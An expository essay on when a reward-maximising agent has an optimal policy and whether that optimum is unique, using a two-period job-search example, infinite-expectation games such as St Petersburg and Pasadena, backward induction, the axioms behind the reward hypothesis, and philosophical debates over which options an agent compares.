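# Does a reward-maximising agent have a best possible trajectory? How to test whether an optimum exists and is unique

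## What an optimum is and how it can fail to exist

In decision theory, an option is optimal when it is available and no other available option has a higher value. Reinforcement learning and dynamic programming apply this idea to agents that act repeatedly and aim for a large total reward over the whole run. Dynamic programming needs a known model of the environment (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*), while reinforcement learning estimates values from sampled experience. Writers in both fields refer to "the optimal policy", which assumes that at least one such policy exists and that there is no more than one. The first assumption is a theorem for finite problems, but it can be false for quite different reasons when an agent has infinitely many options.

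### A job seeker with two periods to live through

*Dynamic Programming* (Sargent and Stachurski, 2024) opens with a small version of a job-search model that McCall published in 1970. Here it is with simple numbers. A worker starts unemployed and has a working life of two periods. In each period, an unemployed worker receives one wage offer, either 30 or 60 with equal probability. A worker who accepts the offer earns that wage from that period on. A worker who rejects it receives an unemployment benefit of 20 for the period and, if another period remains, a new offer.

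The worker is the agent, and everything else is the environment. The state is everything that matters for the present choice, which here means the period, whether the worker has a job, and the current offer. The actions are to accept or reject the offer. The reward is the wage or benefit the worker receives in that period. A trajectory is a complete record of what the agent encounters and does, such as "offer of 30, reject, receive 20, offer of 60, accept, receive 60".

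The return is the total score of one trajectory. Most models multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the trajectory just described has a return of 20 + 0.9 × 60 = 74. If the second offer were 30, the return would be 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 47. Discounting favours reaching rewards sooner. As Zhao (2025) notes in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, without discounting, an agent that earns 1 on reaching a goal gets the same return whether it arrives early or late. Discounting can also keep the return finite when a trajectory never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

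The worker cannot choose between the return of 74 and the return of 47, because chance settles which offer comes second. What the worker can choose is a policy, a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history the agent might face. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, define policies in this general way and single out the stationary ones, which apply one and the same rule to the current state at every step. (A Markov decision process is a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.) The value of a policy is its expected return. From an initial offer of 30, the policy "reject 30 now, accept anything later" has the value ½ × 74 + ½ × 47 = 60.5. In symbols, the value of policy π from state s is

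V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in order and E is the average over everything that chance might do.

### Largest value and least upper bound

The maximum of a set of numbers is a member that no other member exceeds. The supremum is the smallest number that no member exceeds, and it need not belong to the set. The set of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 has no maximum, because for any x in the set, the number halfway between x and 1 is also in the set and is larger. Its supremum is 1, because no member exceeds 1 and, for any number below 1, some member is larger. Adding 1 to the set leaves the supremum unchanged and makes it the maximum as well.

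An agent whose options had exactly these values could get within any positive distance of the supremum, such as 0.01, but never reach it. An option is ε-optimal if its value is at most ε below a finite supremum, so this agent would have an ε-optimal option for every ε above zero but no optimal one. An option attains the supremum if its value equals the supremum.

The standard definition of the best achievable value, V*(s), is the supremum of V^π(s) over all available policies. V* can therefore be a definite number even if no policy has that value. Peng, Stachurski and Yang (2026), in *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity*, note that when the goal is to minimise cost, the existence of a greatest lower bound does not in general guarantee a policy whose cost equals it. Many presentations write "max" instead of the supremum in the definition. This is harmless in finite problems, but in other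 problems it assumes without proof that some policy attains the best value.

### Four ways to have no best option

An option's value may be undefined. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) discusses the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. These totals alternate in sign and grow in size, so they don't approach any limit, not even plus or minus infinity. If an agent received these rewards without discounting, the return of its trajectory would be undefined.

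Chance can cause the same problem for a single choice. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, discusses the Pasadena game, a puzzle due to Nover and Hájek. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even, so the first four payoffs are 2, −2, 8/3 and −4. Weighted by their probabilities, the payoffs contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. The weighted gains add up to infinity and so do the weighted losses, which leaves the expected value undefined rather than infinite. Expected value therefore can't be used to compare the game with a sure payment of 100. Peng and colleagues treat well-defined lifetime values as a minimal precondition for optimising over policies.

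An optimum can also fail to exist when every value is definite but the values have no upper bound. Suppose an agent may name any whole number and will receive that amount. Whatever it names, the next number up is better. *J-P* (2024), a technical report on total expected rewards, gives a sequential example with a list of policies, numbered k = 0, 1, 2, …, in which policy k has a finite expected reward of at least (k + 1)/2. The supremum is infinite and no policy on the list reaches it, but another policy, not on the list, has an infinite expected reward and so counts as optimal. Where no such policy is available, no policy is even nearly optimal, because every finite value is infinitely far from an infinite supremum.

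Even when the supremum is finite, no choice may attain it. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) has an example in which the agent in effect picks a whole number n, then receives n with a small probability and 1 otherwise. If that probability is 1/n, the expected payoff is n × 1/n + 1 × (1 − 1/n) = 2 − 1/n, which approaches 2 as n grows but never reaches it. Picking n at random does not give 2 either, since an average of numbers below 2 is below 2.

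That example uses infinitely many actions, but an optimum can fail to exist with only two if time has no end. In *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021), an agent must reach a target and incurs a cost when it sets out. It can wait as long as it likes at no cost. Discounting makes the cost of setting out smaller with every step of waiting, so leaving at any given time is worse than leaving one step later. Only waiting forever brings the cost down to zero, but then the agent never reaches the target, as it must. There is still no optimal policy even if each step of waiting has a cost of 0.1, when the discount factor is below 0.1.

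The last way an optimum can fail to exist is that some options cannot be compared. Suppose one job pays 60 for long hours, another pays 40 for short hours, and the agent has no rate of exchange between pay and free time. Then neither job is better, and they are not equally good. Both are maximal, because no option is better than either of them, but neither is best, because a best option must be at least as good as every other.

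Policies can look incomparable in this way because each has a separate value for every starting state. Zhao ranks one policy at least as high as another only if its value is at least as high in every state. By that standard, consider two policies for the job seeker:

| Policy | Value if the first offer is 30 | Value if the first offer is 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the first offer, whatever it is | 57 | 114 |
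| Reject the first offer, accept the second | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Reject 30, accept 60, accept any second offer | 60.5 | 114 |

Neither of the policies in the top two rows ranks above the other. The policy in the bottom row combines them and does at least as well as both in every state. In a finite Markov decision process, policies can always be combined this way, so some policy is at least as good as every other in all states at once. Combining policies does not settle how much pay a given amount of free time is worth.

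If two policies tie for the highest value, both are optimal, so an optimum exists but is not unique. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and He, 2026) uses a set of optimal policies, which may have several members and is empty when no optimum exists. Ties also differ from incomparability. A small raise for one of two tied jobs makes it the better one, but the two jobs above may still be incomparable after a small raise for the one with long hours.

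### Why finite problems have an optimum

If an agent has a finite list of options and can compare the values of any two, at least one option is as good as or better than all the others. The agent can find such an option by treating the first as the current best and going down the list, replacing the current best whenever an option has a higher value. For n options, this takes n − 1 comparisons. If some options are incomparable, a finite list still has a maximal option, meaning one that no other option beats, but it may have no best one (*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, 2024). If the list is infinite, the procedure may never end.

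The job seeker with a first offer of 30 has five deterministic plans. Accepting at once is worth 57. Rejecting is worth 60.5 if the worker then accepts either offer, 56 if the worker then accepts only 60, 42.5 if the worker then accepts only 30, and 38 if the worker then rejects everything. The largest of these values is 60.5. None of the infinitely many randomised policies, such as tossing a coin over the first offer, can do better, because the value of a randomised policy is an average of the values of deterministic ones, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

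Listing every policy soon becomes infeasible. With 2 actions, 10 states and 10 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and the time. Backward induction reaches the same answer by solving the last step first and working backward.

The second period is the last, so the worker accepts either offer, since both 30 and 60 exceed the benefit of 20. Before the offer arrives, the second period is therefore worth ½ × 30 + ½ × 60 = 45 to someone still unemployed. In the first period, accepting 30 gives 30 + 0.9 × 30 = 57 and rejecting it gives 20 + 0.9 × 45 = 60.5, so the worker rejects it. Accepting 60 gives 60 + 0.9 × 60 = 114, which is more than 60.5, so the worker accepts it. A worker who considered only the current period would also accept the 30, because it exceeds the benefit of 20.

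The general procedure for T steps, numbered 0 to T − 1, sets u_T(s) = 0 for every state and then computes, for t = T − 1 down to 0,

u_t(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ E[u_{t+1}(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows action a in state s. The proof works backwards too. Suppose u_{t+1} gives the highest value obtainable from step t + 1 onwards. Any policy must take some action a at step t and can collect at most u_{t+1} afterwards, so its value cannot exceed the right-hand side. Taking the maximising action now, and the maximising actions later, achieves exactly that value. With finitely many actions the maximum exists at every stage, and with finitely many steps the argument arrives at the start.

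Schäffeler and Abdulaziz proved backward induction correct in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks each step of a proof. Choosing a maximising action at each stage gives an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the time. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) contains the converse, that every policy that is optimal from each state at each time satisfies the same recursion. Backward induction therefore finds all such policies if it keeps every action that ties for the maximum at each stage.

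Backward induction starts from the last step, so it can't be used when there is no last step, but an optimum may still exist. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz also proved that an optimal stationary policy exists when rewards are bounded, the discount factor is below 1 and each state has finitely many actions. The agent that keeps putting off its target meets all of these conditions but has no optimum, because the target requirement rules out the policy that would have been best. The theorem assumes that the agent can choose any policy.

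### The order of the tests

To find out whether a given agent has an optimum, and whether it has only one, ask in this order:

1. What is the agent choosing: a trajectory, a policy or a single action?
2. Does every option have a definite, finite value?
3. Does some option attain the supremum? The usual grounds for a yes are compactness (roughly, that sequences of options have limits among the options) and a value that does not drop suddenly at those limits. Infinitely many states or actions, and endless futures without discounting, need extra conditions.
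4. Does choosing step by step carry out the best plan?
5. Is the optimum unique?
6. If no option is best, which options are still reasonable to choose?

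## Deciding what is being chosen: a trajectory, a policy or a single action

Whether an agent has a best option depends on what counts as an option. For the job seeker whose first offer is 30, the best trajectory (reject 30, then receive and accept 60) has a return of 74, but the best policy has a value of 60.5. If the options are the two actions available in the first period, rejecting has no definite value until we specify what the job seeker will do with the second offer.

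Schwarz (2020) points out in *Objects of Choice* that even complete knowledge of an agent's beliefs and desires is not enough to predict its choice, because we also need to know which options it compares. Schwarz proposes that the agent must be able to bring about each option by a decision available to it, that every available decision must match some option, and that no option may entail another. Without the first condition, a hiker at a junction might have "lift off into the sky" as an option, and decision theory could then recommend flying.

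An option also should not include facts the agent is unsure of. Schwarz imagines someone who finds a berry that may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. If the option is "eat a blueberry", its expected value leaves out the risk of poisoning, so the option should be "eat this berry". The same objection applies to "reject 30 and then receive an offer of 60", because the worker does not know what the second offer will be.

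### Choosing with and without chance

If chance plays no part, the starting state and a deterministic policy fix every later state, action and reward, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a trajectory. Conversely, the agent can produce any trajectory the environment allows by following a policy that takes that trajectory's action at each step. Policy values and trajectory returns therefore have the same least upper bound, and a best policy exists exactly when a best trajectory does.

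Several policies can produce the same trajectory, because a policy also covers situations that never arise. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) discuss an agent with two states whose action in the first state keeps it there forever. Two policies that differ only in the second state then produce the same history. Someone might still prefer one of them, but no reward could express that preference, because the agent never collects a reward in the second state. Bowling and colleagues rank policies by the histories they produce, so these two count as equally good.

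In a stochastic environment, a policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories. At each step, the environment produces an observation with some probability given the history so far, and the policy then picks an action with some probability given that history and the new observation. The probability of a trajectory is the product of all these probabilities, of which the agent controls only those for its actions.

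Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that gives 10 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. The three possible trajectories have returns of 1, 10 and 0, and the best is the one that returns 10. But the expected return of gambling is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the optimal policy takes the sure reward, and randomising cannot improve on it. The optimal policy never produces the best trajectory, and no policy can produce it with probability above 5%.

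An agent that judged policies by the best trajectory they might produce would take the gamble even with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The gamble has the higher expected return only if the chance of winning exceeds 10%.

### Ranking complete outcomes

Philosophers who study obligation often start from possible worlds, which are complete outcomes that include an agent's whole trajectory and everything else that happens. According to one influential theory, from Feldman's *Doing the Best We Can* (1986), an agent ought, roughly, to do what it does in the best worlds accessible to it, meaning those still open to it at the time.

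The exact rule appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). An agent ought to see to it that p if p occurs in some accessible world and no accessible world without p is at least as good. Cresswell's *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (2005) applies this to a person who can easily row out to save someone from drowning. If some world with the rescue is better than every world without it, the person ought to make the rescue.

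Cresswell also gives an older rule, that an agent ought to do whatever it does in all the best worlds open to it. The two rules agree if all the worlds are comparable and some are best. They differ when every world has a better one. Suppose again that an agent may name any whole number and will receive that amount. There are no best worlds, so everything is trivially true in "all" of them, and the older rule requires the agent both to name 7 and not to name 7. On Feldman's rule, the agent ought to name a number above 100, since naming 101 is better than naming any number up to 100. By the same reasoning it ought to name a number above 1,000, and so on without end. The agent can meet any one of these obligations, but not all of them.

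Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, discusses a similar case, in which God grants an agent as many days in heaven as the number the agent thinks of. Whatever the agent does, it had more reason to do something else that was just as easy, so Portmore draws the harsher conclusion that none of its options is permissible.

Chance makes it harder to say which worlds are accessible. If the world in which the 5% gamble wins counts as accessible, Feldman's rule requires the agent to gamble, because that world is the best of the three. Writers on obligation usually avoid this difficulty by assuming that there is a fact about what would happen if the agent took a given action. Each action then leads to one world, as in a problem without chance. On that assumption, if the gamble would win, the agent ought to take it, even though it cannot know this. Feldman's later article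 *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* describes the complaint that such a principle cannot guide action, and the common response of ranking acts by expected utility. For the gamble, that response gives the same answer as choosing among policies.

### Whether predictable failures count

Even without chance, philosophers disagree about which options to compare. The dispute began in the 1960s with a puzzle about utilitarianism, the view that an agent ought to do whatever produces the most good. Suppose a teacher would produce the most good by opening the window and shutting the door. Castañeda argued that the teacher then ought to do each act, so each must produce more good than every alternative, including the other, which is impossible. Bergström replied that the two acts are not alternatives, because the teacher can do both.

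That reply works for acts the agent can do together. It does not settle how to treat later acts that the agent could do but won't. The standard case, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978, is Professor Procrastinate. A student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job. If the professor declines, someone else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate job. If the professor agrees and then doesn't write the review, the student gets no job. The professor could write the review, but after agreeing would freely fail to.

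Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0. Possibilists say the professor ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts the professor can perform. Actualists say the professor ought to decline, because declining would lead to 6 and agreeing to 0.

Actualists object that a professor who follows the possibilist's advice and agrees will bring about the worst outcome, which looks worse as the stakes rise. Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the review, and a conditional obligation to decline if the review won't get written. They also object that actualism lets people escape obligations merely by being disposed to behave badly. Actualists reply that agreeing is part of both the best and the worst series of acts, and that the worst series is the one that would follow.

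Reinforcement learning can express both views by giving an action a value that depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. Agreeing is worth 10 if the professor follows the best policy afterwards, but 0 under the policy the professor will actually follow. Declining is worth 6 either way. The usual definition of an optimal policy is possibilist in this respect, because it treats later actions as part of what the agent is choosing. An actualist would treat the professor's later conduct as part of the environment. If the professor might write the review, with probability p, agreeing would have an expected value of 10p and would be better than declining when p is above 0.6.

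According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two sides disagree about which of the acts within the professor's power are relevant options. They can still agree about all of these numbers and about what the professor is able to do. Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, accept that the answer varies with the set of options. On their view, the professor ought to decline if the options are "agree" and "decline", but ought to agree and write the review if the options are the complete two-step plans. They must therefore reject the principle that someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them.

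Portmore keeps that principle by judging only maximal options on their own merits. One option entails another if the agent cannot do the first without doing the second, as baking a pumpkin pie entails baking a pie. An option is maximal if no other option entails it, except options equivalent to it in every respect that matters. A non-maximal option is permissible if some permissible option entails it.

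Suppose the best thing you can do is open a bag of cookies and eat just one, but if you opened the bag, you would eat them all and get sick. Opening the bag is a bad option if we judge it by what would follow. Portmore instead judges it by the best option that entails it. He concludes that you ought to open the bag because you ought to open it and eat just one.

This sounds like possibilism, but Portmore has a narrower view of an agent's options. In *Opting for the Best*, they include only what the agent now controls through attitudes that respond to reasons, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. If the professor could now form an intention that would lead to a finished review, then "agree and write the review" is an option, and the professor ought to agree. Otherwise, the plan is not yet an option, and the professor ought to decline. A professor who could bind themselves to writing the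 review would have the better plan available today.

I find this the most useful of the three views for setting up a decision problem, because it means working out what the present choice can bring about.

### When a sum of rewards can express the ranking

Once the options are settled, a further question is whether rewards can express how good they are. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether this is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

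A reward can easily express the goal of following a particular deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) does this with a reward of +1 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. But this requires someone to know the right policy in advance. It is more informative to start with preferences over outcomes and ask when a reward can express them.

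Bowling and colleagues start with preferences over probability distributions on finite histories. They first impose four conditions, or axioms, that von Neumann and Morgenstern used in their theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: for any two distributions, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
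- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which of them is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. In the gamble above, a 10% chance of 10 is exactly as good as a sure 1.

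Preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u on histories such that the agent always prefers the distribution with the higher expected utility. We can then define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. If a history has a utility of 5 before a step and 8 after it, the reward for that step is 3. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened, so computing it may require a complete memory of the past.

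To get a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. Write t·A for step t followed by A. The axiom requires that putting the same step in front of A and B multiplies the difference between them by a discount factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

The rest of the argument is short. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of zero, and let r(t) be the utility of step t on its own. The equation becomes

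u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

Applying this to each step of A in turn makes the utility of a history a discounted sum of rewards. Conversely, any preferences that come from such a sum satisfy all five axioms. So the axioms describe exactly the preferences over finite histories that this kind of reward can express.

Some goals violate the first axiom. If an agent cannot compare a well-paid job with long hours to a worse-paid job with short hours, no reward function can represent its preferences, because any two numbers can be compared. Giving both jobs the same value would wrongly treat them as equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that reward functions cannot represent incomparable goals.

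Goals with constraints can violate independence. Suppose an agent wants as much expected income as possible, provided that its expected safety score is not negative. Option A gives an income of 1 and a safety score of 0, while option B gives an income of 3 and a safety score of −1. The agent prefers A, because B breaks the constraint. Mixing each option equally with C, which gives no income and a safety score of 1, reverses this preference. The mixture with B now meets the constraint, with an expected safety score of 0, and its expected income is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the mixture with A. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained problems do not always fit the reward hypothesis.

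### A ranking that needs memory

A goal can satisfy the first four axioms and still fail the fifth. Bowling and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work by Abel and others, in which an agent should take different actions in two states. Suppose the agent passes through state 1 and then state 2, and can go left or right in each. It prefers any trajectory in which the two choices differ to any in which they match.

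Suppose a reward r on the current state and action expressed this ranking. "Left, then right" is better than "left, then left", and both begin with the same step, so r(2, right) must be larger than r(2, left). But "right, then left" is also better than "right, then right", so r(2, left) must be larger than r(2, right). Both cannot be true, so no such reward exists. A discount factor that depends on the first step does not remove the contradiction, because the first step is the same within each comparison.

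The ranking is coherent. We can express it with a utility of 1 for trajectories in which the two choices differ and 0 for the others, which makes two trajectories best. If the second state also recorded the first choice, an ordinary reward of 1 for choosing differently would express the ranking too. So the rankings that a sum of rewards can express depend on how much of the past the state includes.

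Another solution is to assign a utility to each whole history instead of using rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, do this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones more weight. The value of a policy is the expected utility of the history it produces, and the usual discounted return is one possible utility function. Wyeth and Hutter do not assume that the current state contains everything relevant about the past, although results on when rewards can express preferences typically do. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous.

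Using whole histories also requires deciding how to score histories that stop, because some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite number of steps. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent chooses at each step between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step n is weighted by 1/2ⁿ. If ending means death, with no further reward, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3.

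Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating the end of a prediction as ignorance about what comes next and assuming the worst. The lowest reward in this example is 1, so each missing step counts as 1 instead of 0. That raises the value of always choosing action 2 to 4/3, which is higher than the value of always choosing action 1.

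## Checking that every option has a definite, finite value

If the options are policies, each needs a value before the agent can look for the highest. A policy can lack a finite value because the return of a single trajectory does not converge, or because the average return over trajectories is infinite or undefined even though every trajectory has a finite return.

### Bounded rewards

The easy case is an agent that discounts and whose rewards are never larger than some fixed size R, whether positive or negative. The reward at step t then changes the return by at most γᵗR, so the size of the return is at most

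R + γR + γ²R + … = R(1 + γ + γ² + …).

Let Sₙ be the sum of the first n terms in the brackets. Multiplying Sₙ by γ shifts every term along by one place, so Sₙ − γSₙ = 1 − γⁿ and Sₙ = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). As n grows, γⁿ shrinks to zero and Sₙ approaches 1/(1 − γ). The return of every trajectory therefore lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ). Every policy's value is an average of these returns, so it lies in the same range and is finite.

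With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the rewards from step 100 onwards can change the return by at most 0.9¹⁰⁰ × 10, or about 0.0003.

The argument needs a single R that covers every state and every step. It is not enough for each reward to be finite.

### Rewards that grow

Suppose the reward at step t is 2ᵗ, starting from t = 0, so the discounted reward is (2γ)ᵗ. With γ = 0.4, the return is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. With γ = 0.5, every step adds 1, so the return is infinite. It is also infinite with γ = 0.6, where the terms are 1, 1.2, 1.44, …. If the reward grows more slowly and is just t at step t, the return is finite for every γ below 1, and is 90 when γ = 0.9.

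When rewards depend on the state and the state depends on chance, the same idea becomes a growth condition. Gupta and Mahajan (2026), in *Operator-Theoretic Foundations and Policy Gradient Methods for General MDPs with Unbounded Costs*, give each state s a weight w(s) of at least 1. They measure a function v on the states by its weighted norm, the supremum of |v(s)|/w(s). A function with a finite weighted norm may be unbounded, but it grows no faster than the weight.

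In the simplest version of the condition, the reward in state s is at most C·w(s) in size, and the expected weight of the next state is at most g·w(s). The expected reward t steps later is then at most C·gᵗ·w(s). If gγ is below 1, adding these up with discounting gives

|V(s)| ≤ C·w(s)/(1 − gγ).

Setting every weight to 1, with g = 1 and C = R, gives the bound R/(1 − γ) again. For the doubling rewards, setting w = 2ᵗ, g = 2 and C = 1 gives a bound at the start of 1/(1 − 2γ), which is 5 when γ = 0.4. When γ = 0.6, the condition fails because 2γ is 1.2, which exceeds 1.

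Gupta and Mahajan use a weaker condition, that the "spectral radius" of the discounted transitions under the policy is below 1. The spectral radius is roughly the factor per step by which the discounted weight can grow in the long run, so the discounted weight may grow for a few steps as long as it shrinks over some longer stretch. They prove that any policy that meets this condition has a finite value. Under a further technical condition, they prove the same for some policies that fail the spectral radius condition only because of a part of the state that doesn't affect costs, such as a counter that doubles at every step.

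The growth condition can hold for some policies and fail for others in the same problem. Suppose an agent at position s chooses a number a, incurs a cost of s² + a², and moves to 2s + a. If it starts away from 0 and always chooses a = 0, its position doubles and its cost quadruples at every step, so its total discounted cost is finite only if γ < 1/4. If it instead chooses a = −2s from position s, it moves to 0 in one step and can stay there, for a total cost of 5s². An infinite cost is not a problem for an agent that minimises cost, because it is a definite value and any finite cost is better, but infinite gains are harder to deal with.

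### Infinite expectations

In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game in which every prize is finite but the expected value is infinite. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player 2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. The player wins 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible prizes adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. An agent that maximises expected money would pay any finite price to play, although it has a 75% chance of winning no more than 4.

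Infinite values also create ties between options that are plainly not equally good. Colyvan's Petrograd game pays 1 more than the St Petersburg game however the coin lands, but both have an infinite expected value. Any chance of playing either game, however small, also has an infinite expected value, so a one-in-a-billion chance of playing ties with a 99% chance.

Colyvan proposes comparing two options by the expected difference between their payoffs, which is 1 for these two games. But this doesn't help compare the 99% chance with the one-in-a-billion chance if separate lotteries decide them. The difference is then plus infinity in some cases and minus infinity in others, so the expected difference is undefined.

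Discounting can make the expected value finite. If each toss takes one step and the prize arrives at the end, the value is γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is 9 when γ = 0.9. But if the prizes are 4ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ, the terms become (2γ)ⁿ and the value is infinite again for any γ of 0.5 or more. Every trajectory that ends has a finite return, so checking trajectories one at a time would not reveal that the expected value is infinite.

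Another solution is to distinguish money from its usefulness. In 1728 Cramér suggested that a sensible person has no use for more than 10 or 20 million coins. If prizes stop growing at 2²⁴, about 17 million, the first 24 outcomes each add 1 to the expected value and the rest add 1 together, for a total of 25. Cramér also considered a utility equal to the square root of the money, which gives the game an expected utility of about 2.41, the same as a sure payment of 5.83.

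Taking the square root gives a finite expected utility for these prizes, but not for prizes of 4ⁿ, whose square roots are 2ⁿ. Menger pointed out in 1934 that for any utility function without an upper bound, some list of prizes makes the expected utility infinite, so only a bound on utility rules out every version of the paradox.

Buffon proposed in 1777 to ignore any outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. That leaves the first 13 outcomes, so the game is worth about 13. But each order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so a fixed threshold would make an agent ignore every outcome of a shuffle.

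### Expectations that do not exist

An option's expected value is its total gain minus its total loss, with each possible gain and loss weighted by its probability. If both totals are finite, the expected value is finite. If only the total gain is infinite, the expected value is plus infinity, and if only the total loss is infinite, it is minus infinity. If both are infinite, the expected value does not exist.

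The Pasadena game has no expected value, because the sum of its terms depends on the order in which we add them. In the order of the tosses, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If we take one gain and then two losses each time, the same terms add up to half as much, about 0.35. Riemann proved that such a series can be reordered to give any total, including plus or minus infinity. Nover and Hájek imagine the payoffs written on a stack of cards that someone drops and picks up in a different order. The game has not changed, so its value should not depend on the order.

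A gamble can have no expected value even if its distribution is symmetric around zero. The Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + v²)), is an example. Large values are likely enough that the expected gain and the expected loss are both infinite, so the overall expected value is undefined. Repeating the gamble and averaging the results doesn't help, because the average of any number of independent draws has the same distribution as a single draw.

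Options without expected values can still be easy to compare. The Altadena game pays 1 more than the Pasadena game in every outcome, so it is clearly better. One principle that explains this is stochastic dominance, which ranks one option above another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. *Exceeding Expectations* argues that, when an agent is uncertain enough about background factors, this principle supports most of the plausible conclusions of expected value reasoning.

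### Whether the future has an expected value

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, an article in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, argues that the total value of humanity's future may have the same kind of distribution as the payoffs in these games. The argument's premises are that a life counts equally no matter when someone lives it, that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in all lives, and that prospects are ranked by expected value.

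Wilkinson first considers the simple argument that someone might one day play a Pasadena game with moral stakes, and that any nonzero chance of this would leave the future without an expected value. Wilkinson finds the argument unconvincing because it may be reasonable to give such an odd game a probability of zero.

The main argument uses a model of the distant future. Life spreads to clusters so far apart that the expansion of the universe eventually stops events in one from affecting the others. In each period, every cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as high a chance of founding a new one. Suppose these chances are equal and there is one cluster at the start. Life is then certain to die out eventually, but the expected number of clusters is 1 in every period, so the expected total over all periods is infinite. If life is equally likely to be good or bad on average, the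 expected gains and expected losses are both infinite.

Wilkinson replaces this model with the Aquila game, a simpler distribution with similar extremes. Its density is a/(b + |v|^(3/2)), where a and b are positive constants.

Wilkinson answers three objections:

- Growth may be unable to continue forever. Wilkinson replies that we do not know this, and that the Aquila game gives no probability to an infinite total anyway.
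- A single catastrophe might destroy every cluster at once. Wilkinson replies that there is some chance that physics allows no such catastrophe, and that even a small chance of the Aquila game leaves the whole prospect without an expected value.
- Good futures may be more likely than bad ones. Wilkinson replies that this makes the distribution lopsided, but the gains and losses are still both infinite.

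The first two replies depend on giving some positive probability to a model with no limit on total value. Being unsure where the limit lies is not enough, because an agent could allow for limits of any size and still have a finite expected value if it gave higher limits low enough probabilities. I think the argument shows how easily an expected value can fail to exist, but not that our evidence requires us to accept such a model.

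If Wilkinson is right, we can't use expected value to conclude that two breakfast cereals are equally good, even if they have the same effects on the future. One solution is a utility function that flattens out for very large gains and losses. Wilkinson's example is a square root, which still leaves the expected gains and losses infinite, but a cube root makes them finite.

Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value. Colyvan suggests comparing options by the expected difference between them. This gives the right answer when one option saves an extra life and leaves the distant future unchanged, but no answer when the options differ in humanity's chance of survival. Easwaran proposes using the value that the average of many repetitions approaches, which fails for the Aquila game because the average does not converge.

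Wilkinson's own solution, invariant value, leaves out equal shares of probability from the best and worst outcomes, calculates the expected value of the rest, and takes the limit as the excluded shares shrink to zero. This gives the Aquila game a value of 0. An extended version, which compares two options directly, can also rank options that change the chance of survival.

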